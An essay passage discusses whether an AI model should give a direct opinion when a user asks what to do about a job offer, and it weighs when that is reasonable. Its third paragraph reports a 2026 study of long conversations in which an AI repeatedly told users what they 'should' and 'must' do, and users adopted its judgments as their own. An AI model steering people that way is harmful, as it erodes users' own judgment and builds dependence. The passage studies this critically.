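Suppose a user has a job offer and writes, "Just tell me what to do." Sturgeon and colleagues use quitting a job as an example of a decision that a model should not make in a brief exchange. Their concern is reasonable when the assistant knows nothing else, but it could learn more by asking about the pay, how secure each job is, and why the user is hesitating.

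If a new job pays more, seems equally secure and involves work the user has wanted to do for years, and the user's only worry is disappointing their manager, the assistant can say, "From what you've told me, I'd take it." It should give its reasons and say what would change its view, such as a sick parent who needs the user nearby. People can usually find another job if the new one doesn't work out, so a mistaken opinion about a job would probably do less harm than one about a pregnancy. The company that makes the assistant should still check whether it favors safe jobs or bold moves regardless of who is asking.

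Even reasonable opinions can become a problem if the user starts asking for one on everything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which an AI repeatedly told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking whether their choices were okay and often adopted the AI's judgments as their own standards. If this user comes back the next day to ask whether to buy a new coat for the job, the assistant could first ask what the user thinks.
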